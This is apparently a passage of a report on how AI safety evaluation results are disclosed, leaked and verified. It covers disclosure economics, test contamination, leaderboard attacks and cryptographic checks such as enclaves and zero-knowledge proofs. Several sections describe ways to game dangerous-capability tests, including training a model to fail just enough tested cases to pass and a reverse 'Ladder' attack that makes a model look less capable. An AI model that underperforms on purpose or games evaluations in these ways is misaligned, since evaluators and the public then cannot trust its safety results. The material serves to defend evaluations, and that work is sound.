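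### Why silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their products may end up revealing it even if nobody requires it. Suppose four AI developers have models that solved 20, 40, 60 and 80 dangerous cases, and readers know the four scores but not which developer has which. If all four stay silent, readers assume that each model solved the average, 50. The developer with 20 can look safer by publishing. Readers then assume that the remaining three average 60, so the developer with 40 publishes too. The average for the last two is 70, so the developer with 60 publishes, and only the developer with 80 stays silent.

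In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. With only two possible verdicts, this reasoning takes one step, because every developer that passed has a reason to publish and silence therefore suggests a fail.

If this argument worked perfectly, voluntary publication of passes would be enough, and nobody would need a rule requiring developers to publish fails. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions it depends on. Most of them are doubtful for AI safety verdicts:

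| Assumption | Does it hold for AI safety verdicts? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one dimension | No. A model can be weak in biology and strong in hacking |
| Sellers fully know their own quality, and buyers don't | Partly. Developers know their test results, but the tests can be wrong |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. A detailed result can reveal trade secrets or help attackers |
| Sellers don't react strategically to one another | No. A few large companies watch each other closely |
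| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Doubtful. Many customers care more about what a model can do |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A security firm may want the hacking skills that worry a government |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful |
| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | No. Developers keep many results private |

In a capability evaluation, as in the fifth and sixth rows, a fail means that the model is good at something dangerous, and some of that skill is also useful for legitimate work. A developer may be happy to announce that its model failed a hacking test, because the announcement also advertises the model's abilities. Readers therefore can't assume that developers will always hide fails and publish passes.

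The argument also weakens if some developers have no result to publish, because a developer that withholds a fail then looks the same as one that never ran a test. In 2025, for half of the companies they reviewed, Ho and Berg could not tell whether the company had tested for biological risk at all. A public notice of each evaluation, even without the verdict, would show whose models had been tested.

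People also don't reliably treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one person had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets very little such feedback about AI models, since nobody announces afterwards what an unpublished evaluation found. An attacker looking for a capable model has a much stronger reason to notice a missing pass than an ordinary customer does, so silence could mislead the public while still informing the people from whom the evaluator most wants to withhold the result.

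Developers sometimes have harmless reasons for not announcing a pass. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that sellers may withhold good news if the standard is weak or if people already think well of them, because boasting about an easy achievement can make a seller look bad. A developer with a strong reputation for safety might not announce that its model passed a test nearly every model passes. Dranove and Jin add that a seller with a good result today may fear having to disclose a worse one later. This probably applies to AI more than to most products, because a developer that announces a pass this year may have to explain next year why its more capable model has no pass to announce.

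Requiring developers to publish every verdict can backfire if testing is optional. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. A developer could similarly avoid commissioning a test that its model might fail. A publication rule would work better alongside a rule about which tests developers must commission.

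### Why certifiers choose low bars and coarse grades

An evaluator chooses how much its verdict reveals, and its reasons may have little to do with misuse. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, models a profit-maximising certifier with no competitors. In a range of settings, its best choice is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, explain why this is profitable. The certifier passes all but the very worst sellers, so almost every seller pays for a certificate, and each will pay a lot to avoid being grouped with the worst.

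The assumptions fit AI evaluation only loosely, because there are several evaluators and some are nonprofits or government bodies. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Dranove and Jin are less optimistic about competition, because sellers can choose the most lenient certifier. They cite car emissions inspectors, who may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency attracts customers.

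Even an evaluator that charges nothing has some reason to be lenient, since it depends on developers for access to their next models. So when an evaluator sets the standard for passing, readers should ask how many models have failed, because a pass may convey very little if none have.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen offer a more favourable explanation of coarse grades. They assume that the certifier wants to inform the public as well as possible, but that certification is voluntary and costs the seller something. Mediocre sellers stay away if the certifier publishes exact scores, but may apply if it publishes only "pass", because the public will then group them with better sellers. The public therefore learns something about more sellers.

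In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Suppose applying costs a seller as much as losing 40 points of reputation. If exact scores are published, only sellers above 80 apply. The public assumes everyone else averages 40, so a seller at 60 would gain only 20 points by applying, which is less than the cost. If only a pass or fail is published and the pass mark is 50, sellers who pass average 75 and the rest average 25. Passing is then worth 50 points, so everyone above the mark applies.

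| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error in the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 points |
| Exact scores | Sellers above 80 | 21 points |
| Pass/fail, with a pass mark of 50 | Sellers above 50 | 14 points |
| "Pass" from 40 to 80, and exact scores above 80 | Sellers above 40 | 10 points |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. In this example, pass/fail gives a smaller typical error than exact scores only if the cost is more than about 31 points. At a cost of 10 points, exact scores would leave a typical error of less than 3 points, and pass/fail would leave 14. The argument therefore supports hiding scores only when publishing them would drive away many of the developers whose models the public wants to know about.

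The last row is what Harbaugh and Rasmusen call an "honors" scheme, and they prove that the best choice in their model is always either this or plain pass/fail. For a capability evaluation, such a scheme would publish exact scores for clearly harmless models and only "pass" for those closer to the threshold. Some experts gave the Frontier Model Forum similar advice, to disclose more when results are reassuring, but they were thinking about safety claims and misuse rather than participation.

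The model's main assumption holds for now, since AI evaluations are mostly voluntary, take developers' time and staff, and carry some risk of embarrassment. Two other assumptions are weaker. The first is that sellers already know their own quality, so nobody applies and then fails. Developers run their own tests first and can often guess the result, but outside evaluators do surprise them. The second is that the certifier measures quality perfectly, whereas the 100-case test gives the wrong verdict for 13% to 18% of models near the pass mark. The model also leaves out misuse, and including it would strengthen the case for coarse grades.

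If testing became compulsory, evaluators would no longer need coarse grades to attract developers. Compulsory product labels tend to be more detailed than voluntary ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that, among environmental labels in wealthy countries, only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the actual energy use.

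### Bank stress tests

Regulators who test banks have a different reason to withhold results. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models banks that get into trouble if their capital falls below a critical level. A bank can protect itself by selling its risky assets at a price that reflects what the market believes about the bank. If the market can't tell strong banks from weak ones, weak banks get a higher price than they otherwise would, which can keep their capital above the critical level.

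Suppose a bank is safe only if the market values it at 100 or more, and three banks have assets worth 130, 70 and 40. If the regulator publishes nothing, the market values each bank at the average of 80, and none is safe. If it publishes everything, only the first bank is safe. If it gives the first two banks a high grade and the third a low one, the market values the first two at 100 each, and both are safe. Two grades therefore keep more banks safe than publishing everything or nothing. In good times, when the average is above 100, the regulator does best by publishing nothing.

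This version assumes the banks don't already know what the regulator found. If they do, a strong bank will refuse to sell at a price set for weaker ones, so the regulator generally has to use more grades. Under some further conditions, the best policy is to publish everything.

In this model, secrecy about stress test results helps mainly because a weak bank can raise money when the market mistakes it for a strong one, and the money makes it safer. A dangerous AI model doesn't become safer when the public mistakes it for a harmless one, so bank stress tests are a poor precedent for secrecy in AI evaluations. The nearest parallel is that secrecy can keep an attacker from knowing which of several AI models to use, but only until the attacker tries them.

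Goldstein and Leitner note that when the United States published bank stress test results in 2009, the government also guaranteed capital for banks that could not raise it privately. Investors learned at the same time which banks were weak and that help was available. An evaluator could similarly announce a fail together with the safeguard the developer has added and the result of a retest.

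## How much of the test leaks to the developer through its results?

Evaluators usually test a developer's models more than once. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, and OpenAI could have used what it learned from the first evaluation to prepare for the second. Results reveal part of a test even if the evaluator never shares a question. A developer could use them to adjust its model to that test, and later scores would then be a weaker measure of the model's general abilities.

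In a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is a pass, a developer may be tempted to make the model fail the tested cases while it can still solve similar ones. Suppose that in the earlier example, where solving 50 or more of the 100 cases is a fail, model E solves 55. If the developer trains it to get six of those 55 wrong, it scores 49 and passes. On a fresh set of cases, it might still solve about 55%.

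Even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, staff who read the cases their model solved would naturally remove training data on those topics first, and might not think of neighbouring topics that the test left out.

### Contamination by published cases

A model can become fitted to a test through contamination, where the test cases get into the training data, or through adaptive overfitting, where the developer sees only the results but uses them to adjust the model between attempts. Keeping the test cases secret prevents contamination but not adaptive overfitting.

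Contamination is common in public tests. Xu and colleagues, cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training small language models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

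The researchers estimate that even one copy made almost all the models better at predicting the test's reference solutions than unlimited training on clean data would have. That estimate extrapolates a long way, since the largest model had only 344 million parameters. The figure of 100 copies also may not hold for bigger models or other subjects.

Fewer copies may be enough later in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on ordinary examples plus three copies of six tests. The model averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% when it was fine-tuned on a similar number of clean examples.

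In a capability evaluation, this kind of accident makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer direction for an error. The higher score is also partly accurate, because a model that has memorised the answers to hazardous questions can repeat them to anyone who asks. In a safeguard evaluation, by contrast, a model trained on the published harmful prompts, paired with refusals, may refuse those prompts but answer reworded versions. Evaluators who publish safeguard cases should therefore expect later models to look safer on them than they are.

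### What case-level results give away

Case-level results show the developer which cases to target. For model E, they list the 55 cases the model solved, and the developer has to make it fail only six of them. The developer also needs the questions, but these normally pass through its servers during the test. If it kept them and can match them to the case numbers, a single report is enough. With only the total, the developer would know that the model had to fail six more cases, but not which cases it had solved.

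A developer needs case-level results to make honest repairs, so once the evaluator has shared them, it should retire those cases and write new ones for the retest.

### How total scores can give away the answers

A developer can exploit total scores too, if it gets enough of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine learning competitions, in which participants submit answers to questions whose correct answers the host keeps secret. The host reports each submission's score on a public leaderboard. For yes/no questions, the attack has four steps:

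1. Submit many lists of completely random answers.
2. Look at the score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

With 100 questions and 200 random lists, about half of the lists survive, and these have about 54% of the answers right on average. They do better than 50% only by luck, but on any given question, slightly more than half of them are likely to be right. A majority vote over these roughly 100 lists should therefore score about 78%. The attacker hasn't read any of the questions and would still score about 50% on a new set.

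Blum and Hardt prove that the attacker's advantage grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. They also simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final submission scored well above 50% on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because the proof holds even when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions and 10 points for 100.

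A developer could run the attack in reverse to make its model look less capable. It would submit versions that each fail a random half of the questions, keep the versions with unusually low scores, and train a final version to fail the questions that most of those versions failed. This would take dozens or hundreds of runs, which an outside evaluator with four days of access would not provide. The attack is more realistic against an automated test that the developer can run as often as it likes.

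Scores by category leak more than a single total. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports a similar attack on four collections of language model tests. Each submission was a program that sent every question to one of two existing models, with the model for each question chosen at random in advance. The attacker then combined the promising programs by majority vote. In one version, the attacker learned a program's total score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the program's score on every task unless an earlier program had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

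| Average over the four collections | Total scores only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones | 48.5% | 95.2% |
| Large gap between reported and fresh scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one collection and 32,768 on each of the others, so these figures are weak evidence about a developer with a handful of attempts. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their result still matters for a query service that tells the developer how many cases its model solved in each category. Those counts are much more useful than a total for fixing the model, but reporting them makes the test unreliable sooner.

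### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence is to release fewer scores. Their Ladder mechanism compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the host releases it. Otherwise the host repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

If a submission must beat the previous best by five percentage points before the host reports a new score, the host can release only about 20 new scores, however many submissions it receives. Most of the random lists in the attack would get the same reply, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones had scored slightly above chance. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n questions, the error in the reported best score is at most a constant times the cube root of log(kn)/n. For a test with 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to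 1,000 raises that limit by about 13%, whereas the attacker's advantage under ordinary scoring grows tenfold.

The host can also calculate the margin from the data, by requiring an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If two versions of a model get different results on 20 of 100 cases, the margin is about 4.5 points. Honest participants seem to lose little under this rule, since the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition.

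A safety evaluator would have to adapt the Ladder, because it hides deterioration. In a capability evaluation, a lower score counts as an improvement, so if an early version of a model solved 30 cases and a later one solved 60, the Ladder would keep reporting 30. The evaluator could use it for routine feedback during development, but should always announce when a version crosses the threshold.

The evaluator should also keep one record for all of a developer's models. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a developer's product teams each commissioned the same test, the developer would in effect hold several accounts.

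### What ten passes and fails can reveal

A pass or fail tells the developer at most one bit per attempt, which makes it possible to put a firm limit on the damage. Suppose the developer gets k verdicts on the same n independent cases, adjusts its model after each one, and learns nothing else about the test. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Whatever the developer's method is, each sequence of verdicts leads it to one particular final model. There are 2^k possible sequences, so there are at most 2^k possible final models, and none of them depends on the cases in any other way.
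2. For any single model chosen without knowledge of the cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that its test score differs from its true solve rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
3. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2^k models is at most 2^k times as large.
4. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the final model's test score and its true rate is therefore at most

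√( (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the general argument, which bounds overfitting by counting the possible replies. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) has a version that gives this formula directly.

For ten verdicts and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.23 with 100 cases and 0.07 with 1,000. If the final model solves 49 of 100 cases, its true rate could be as high as 72%. If it solves 490 of 1,000, the true rate is at most about 56%. The same counting works for other kinds of feedback:

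| What the developer learns from each of ten attempts | Largest gap, 100 cases | Largest gap, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Pass or fail | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| The exact total | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| The grade for every case | No limit | No limit |

A longer test helps in the first three rows but not in the last, because each added case also gives the developer another grade to learn from. Even a single set of case-level results allows a gap of about 0.6, whether the test has 100 cases or 1,000.

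A developer that keeps submitting until it passes, and then stops, learns less than one bit per attempt. Its earlier verdicts must all have been fails, so there are only ten versions it could pass with. This lowers the limit for 100 cases from 0.23 to 0.17.

The formula depends on strict assumptions, though. If the cases come in ten all-or-nothing categories, like model B's, n is effectively 10 and the limit is a useless 0.73. The formula also fails if the developer sees the questions, because the developer could then grade the answers itself. An evaluator that wants this protection must either rely on the developer's promise not to store questions or run a double-blind evaluation. It also can't give the developer extra details under a separate agreement.

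### Why the worst case seems rare

These limits cover every method a developer could use, including one designed to exploit the test. They also add up the chances of error for all possible models as if those errors never coincided. In practice, successive versions of a model are similar and tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, so the developer has fewer chances to score well by luck than the formula assumes.

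Researchers have reused some tests for years with surprisingly little harm. When they built new versions of two famous image recognition tests, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews this work and attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, not to adaptive overfitting, in which repeated use of a test tunes models to it.

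Bertran and colleagues think overfitting is rare because successful methods can be described in a few words, too few to capture much about the quirks of a particular test. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. Some agents received a numerical score after each attempt, and others learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best. The agents that received only this yes-or-no feedback did as well as those that received scores, or better.

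The researchers also ran agents that had access to the test data and instructions to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the resulting models scored over 10% better on the reused data than on fresh data. The reassuring evidence comes from people and agents trying to build better models. A developer trying to get a dangerous model past a threshold is more like the agents told to maximise the score by any means, so past experience with ordinary tests is weak evidence that safety tests will hold up as well.

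If restricting feedback hardly hinders honest developers, evaluators may as well do it. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that repeatedly modified a program for classifying land by its tree cover. Over 200 rounds, the agent learned only which of its changes, if any, had been accepted. Their method for deciding which changes to accept approved only real improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by competing methods were not real improvements. The final program was also within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. But they had 2,000 or 10,000 test cases, and their method requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. On a test with a few hundred expert-written questions, it might soon reject nearly every real improvement.

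### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can benefit from results without adjusting anything, by testing many versions and releasing the one that did best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The 27 privately tested versions mentioned earlier were Meta's, leading up to Llama 4's release, and the total was 43 including the image leaderboard. The researchers couldn't see those models' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

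The researchers entered models of their own to estimate the possible gain. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The scores had margins of error of around 20 points or more, so luck alone could explain the first gap and much of the second. This supports their argument, because a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that luck.

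"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested what developers could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. When the share of arena conversations in a model's training data was raised from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, so the model had mostly become better at this kind of test.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, says that any developer may test several versions and that the bias from selecting one disappears quickly as new votes come in. This seems a fair point about a leaderboard that constantly gets new questions, but a safety test with a fixed set of cases has no such correction. If a developer tested 27 versions, each on its own 100 cases, and each had a true rate of solving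 55% of dangerous cases, the chance that at least one passed would be about 98%.

Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions each developer can have at a time, for example to three. Under a policy updated in April, Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the version they tested before release is the one they intend to release. This stops developers from testing one model and releasing another, but they can still test several versions and choose the one that happened to score highest.

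### How evaluators protect their tests

In addition to its policy of reporting summary statistics, SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests. It also adds "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find, and checks whether its tasks have become public.

SecureBio also holds back some tasks from every outside organisation and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A model that had learned to fail only the familiar tasks would do better on the held-back ones. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 familiar tasks and 30 of 50 held-back tasks, a gap of 20 points. If both sets were equally hard and the developer had done nothing wrong, a gap of 20 points or more would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but a gap of ten or more would arise about a quarter of the time. A held-back set of this size can therefore reveal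 heavy tuning, but it would probably miss the six changed answers that let model E pass.

Held-back tasks also become less useful with repeated use. To run them on a closed model, the evaluator normally has to send them through the developer's systems, and if it tells the developer about a mismatch, it reveals a little more of the test. The evaluator therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, which is expensive when only a few experts can write them.

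The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying a more centralised approach. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) describes in a plan dated 24 July, lets organisations contribute private datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a "sequestered" environment, so that nobody can train a model on the test data, and then publishes each model's name, scores and uncertainty on a leaderboard. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it posts the results of all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them. A developer therefore can't submit many versions and hide all but the best.

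Publishing exact scores gives developers more feedback than a pass or fail, but the extra feedback distorts scores less when the test is large. One of AITE's first three tests has 10,000 trials. If a test of that size graded each case right or wrong, ten exact scores could create a gap of at most about seven percentage points between a system's test score and its performance on new cases. The limit is the same for ten pass/fail verdicts on a 1,000-case test.

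AITE doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. Its first tasks involve controlling quantum devices, checking human genome data and recognising emergencies in images, and the overview lists only one example model. NIST could probably protect hazardous biology questions in the same environment, but it would have to reconsider the leaderboard, because would-be attackers could use it to find the highest-scoring model.

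## Can outsiders verify a result they are not allowed to see?

When NIST runs a hidden test in its own sealed environment, readers have to trust NIST to report the scores correctly. Readers of a private evaluation have to trust the evaluator, and often the developer too. Cryptography can replace some of that trust by letting an evaluator prove, without publishing any test cases, that nobody has altered its records since a certain date, or that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test.

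### Committing to the results with a hash

The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

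An evaluator that publishes a hash of its case records commits itself to them. It should publish the hash before the developer or anyone else has seen the results and could object. If it later shows the records to an auditor, the auditor can hash them and check that the hashes match.

With a single hash of the whole file, the auditor would have to see every record. A Merkle tree lets the evaluator reveal records one at a time. For a test with four cases, it works like this:

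1. The evaluator adds a long random number to each record and hashes the result, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 and h34 together to get a single hash, the root, and publishes it.

To reveal case 3, the evaluator gives the auditor record 3, its random number, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the record with its random number to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If this matches the published root, record 3 hasn't changed, and the auditor has learned nothing about the other three cases. Revealing one case out of 100 takes about seven extra hashes, and one out of a million takes about 20.

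The random numbers matter because many records are easy to guess. If record 3 contained only "case 3, solved", anyone who saw h3 could hash "case 3, solved" and "case 3, failed" and see which one matched.

The root proves that nobody has changed the records since the evaluator published it. It doesn't prove that the test was good or that the records were accurate to begin with. An auditor can catch some false grades by regrading a random sample. Suppose model E solved 55 of 100 cases, and the evaluator marked six of those as failed before publishing the root, so that the model would pass with 49. An auditor who regrades 20 cases has about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the six, and regrading 50 raises that to about 99%. The auditor has to choose the cases, because the evaluator would leave out the six it had altered.

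The root is also useful when only the developer can query the results. If a court or an auditor later demands a record, the developer can't substitute a more flattering version, even if the evaluator has destroyed its own copy. The evaluator should publish the root in a public log with one entry for each evaluation. Otherwise it could publish several roots for different versions of the results and later use whichever suited it.

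### A public test with hidden answers

Hashes can also protect an answer key. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions of a hazardous test in plain text but only the hashes of the answers. Anyone could then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches. If the model is open to the public, outsiders could check an evaluator's score this way without seeing the answer key.

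Several experts build the test. Each writes questions and sends them to the auditor with hashed answers. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who send back their own hashed answers. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes don't match. The auditor never sees an answer in plain text.

Bricman points out that the answers have to be unambiguous and obscure. An answer that differs by one character has a completely different hash, so a question might ask for the standard name of a chemical but not for an explanation. The answers have to be obscure because an attacker can hash every plausible answer until one matches. Including the question in each hash slows this down by forcing the attacker to start again for every question, and a deliberately slow hash function can limit one processor core to about one guess a minute.

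Even so, an attacker could find the answer to a question with four possible answers in at most four minutes. If the answer is on a list of 10,000 chemicals, trying them all takes about a week on one core but less than two hours on 100 cores. An attacker could also ask a language model for the 100 most likely answers and try only those.

Hashmarks are therefore best for questions that are harmless to read but hard to answer. This excludes many safety tests, because a full set of questions can reveal the evaluator's threat model. Hashmarks make errors in the answer key hard to find. If an outside expert's answer doesn't match the key, the expert can't tell which is wrong. Agreement among the original experts reduces this problem, but they could all make the same mistake. Bricman also acknowledges that the method can't detect a model that knows an answer and gives a different one.

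### How a secure enclave works

Committing to the records doesn't show that the outputs came from the model. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, can provide evidence that they did. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it.

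Trask and colleagues describe how an evaluator and a developer can use an enclave without trusting each other, by checking the distant machine's software. This check is called remote attestation.

1. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it.
2. **Signed report.** The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a new public key for this enclave. The manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
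3. **Verification.** The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Each also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. **Release of data.** If everything matches, the developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
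5. **Output.** Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever recipients they agreed on.

The hashes in the report are useful only if people know which software they belong to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hashes. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution by publishing it.

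Sometimes the developer's code for running the model is also a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let a party hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

An enclave still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Users usually assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together against them. The hardware can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several published attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about where data sits in memory.

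### The double-blind pilots

The UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined first tried this arrangement in 2024, using a public model, GPT-2, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. According to Beers and Toner, the run took less than two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, which certified that it had run only the code both sides had approved. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial gave useful feedback on security and usability, but acknowledges that it didn't protect either side's real secrets.

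*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced pilots with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in August, alongside the technical paper by Trask and colleagues. AVERI tested the model on AILuminate prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

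For the AILuminate test, the model ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud, and an Intel processor encrypted the main memory. Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

Trask and colleagues report three weaknesses in the set-up:

- Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
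- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build used private signing keys. The source code was open, though, and Google had published the expected hashes.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, but had to rely partly on Google to confirm that they were hidden. The pilot therefore seems to protect better against accidental leaks than against a determined developer. Using another company's cloud would help, but Google would then have to send its model to a competitor's data centre.

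Because the choice of who receives the results is a separate setting, the same technology could support any of the three modes:

| Mode | What the enclave would send |
|---|---|
| Public reporting | A signed table of the case-level results, for anyone to read |
| Lab-private encrypted reporting | The same table, encrypted with the developer's public key |
| Blinded pass/fail reporting | A signed verdict |

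To sign a verdict, the enclave would need to grade the answers automatically, whereas AVERI's staff graded them in the pilot. It could then delete the scores, so that even the evaluator would know only whether the model had passed. This would keep the scores very secure, but nobody could check later whether the grader was faulty. The technical paper doesn't give Gemini's scores, so hiding the questions from Google didn't inform the public about the model.

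### Linking a score to the model in use

A verified score is not much use if the developer offers customers a different model. For Arena's leaderboard, the safeguard was a written promise that the two models were the same. Schnabl and colleagues propose a technical check. After the test, an enclave posts a statement to a public log, linking one overall score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The developer later serves customers from an enclave that compares the loaded model's hash with the log and shuts down if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

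Their prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in Amazon's enclaves, using ordinary processors and no GPU. The team ran 500 prompts from each of three tests.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a GPU version could cost as little as five times normal use. Trask and colleagues, citing earlier tests by Nvidia, say their GPU enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed, so cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

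The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. An enclave can certify that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If a compressed model passed a test of dangerous capabilities, the full model might still fail.

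The log also doesn't prevent a developer from testing many versions in private and sending only the safest-looking one to the enclave. The score would be real but inflated by luck, as the best score from several evaluations would be. Logging the start of every official run, as well as its result, would at least stop the developer from hiding official runs that went badly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

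A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to evaluation results, using a kind of proof that is short and quick to check.

One system first converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations. The developer then runs the model on each test case and generates a proof that weights matching a published hash produce that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer can publish all the proofs with the model's outputs, or use a further proof to show only that the overall score is correct. Readers who see the outputs can look for patterns the developer never mentioned, but those who see only the score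 learn about as little as they would from any other aggregate result.

Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the model with the same hash, and they only need to challenge a sample of replies. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 100 random challenges would have a 99% chance of catching it. If it did so for only 1%, the chance would be about 63%.

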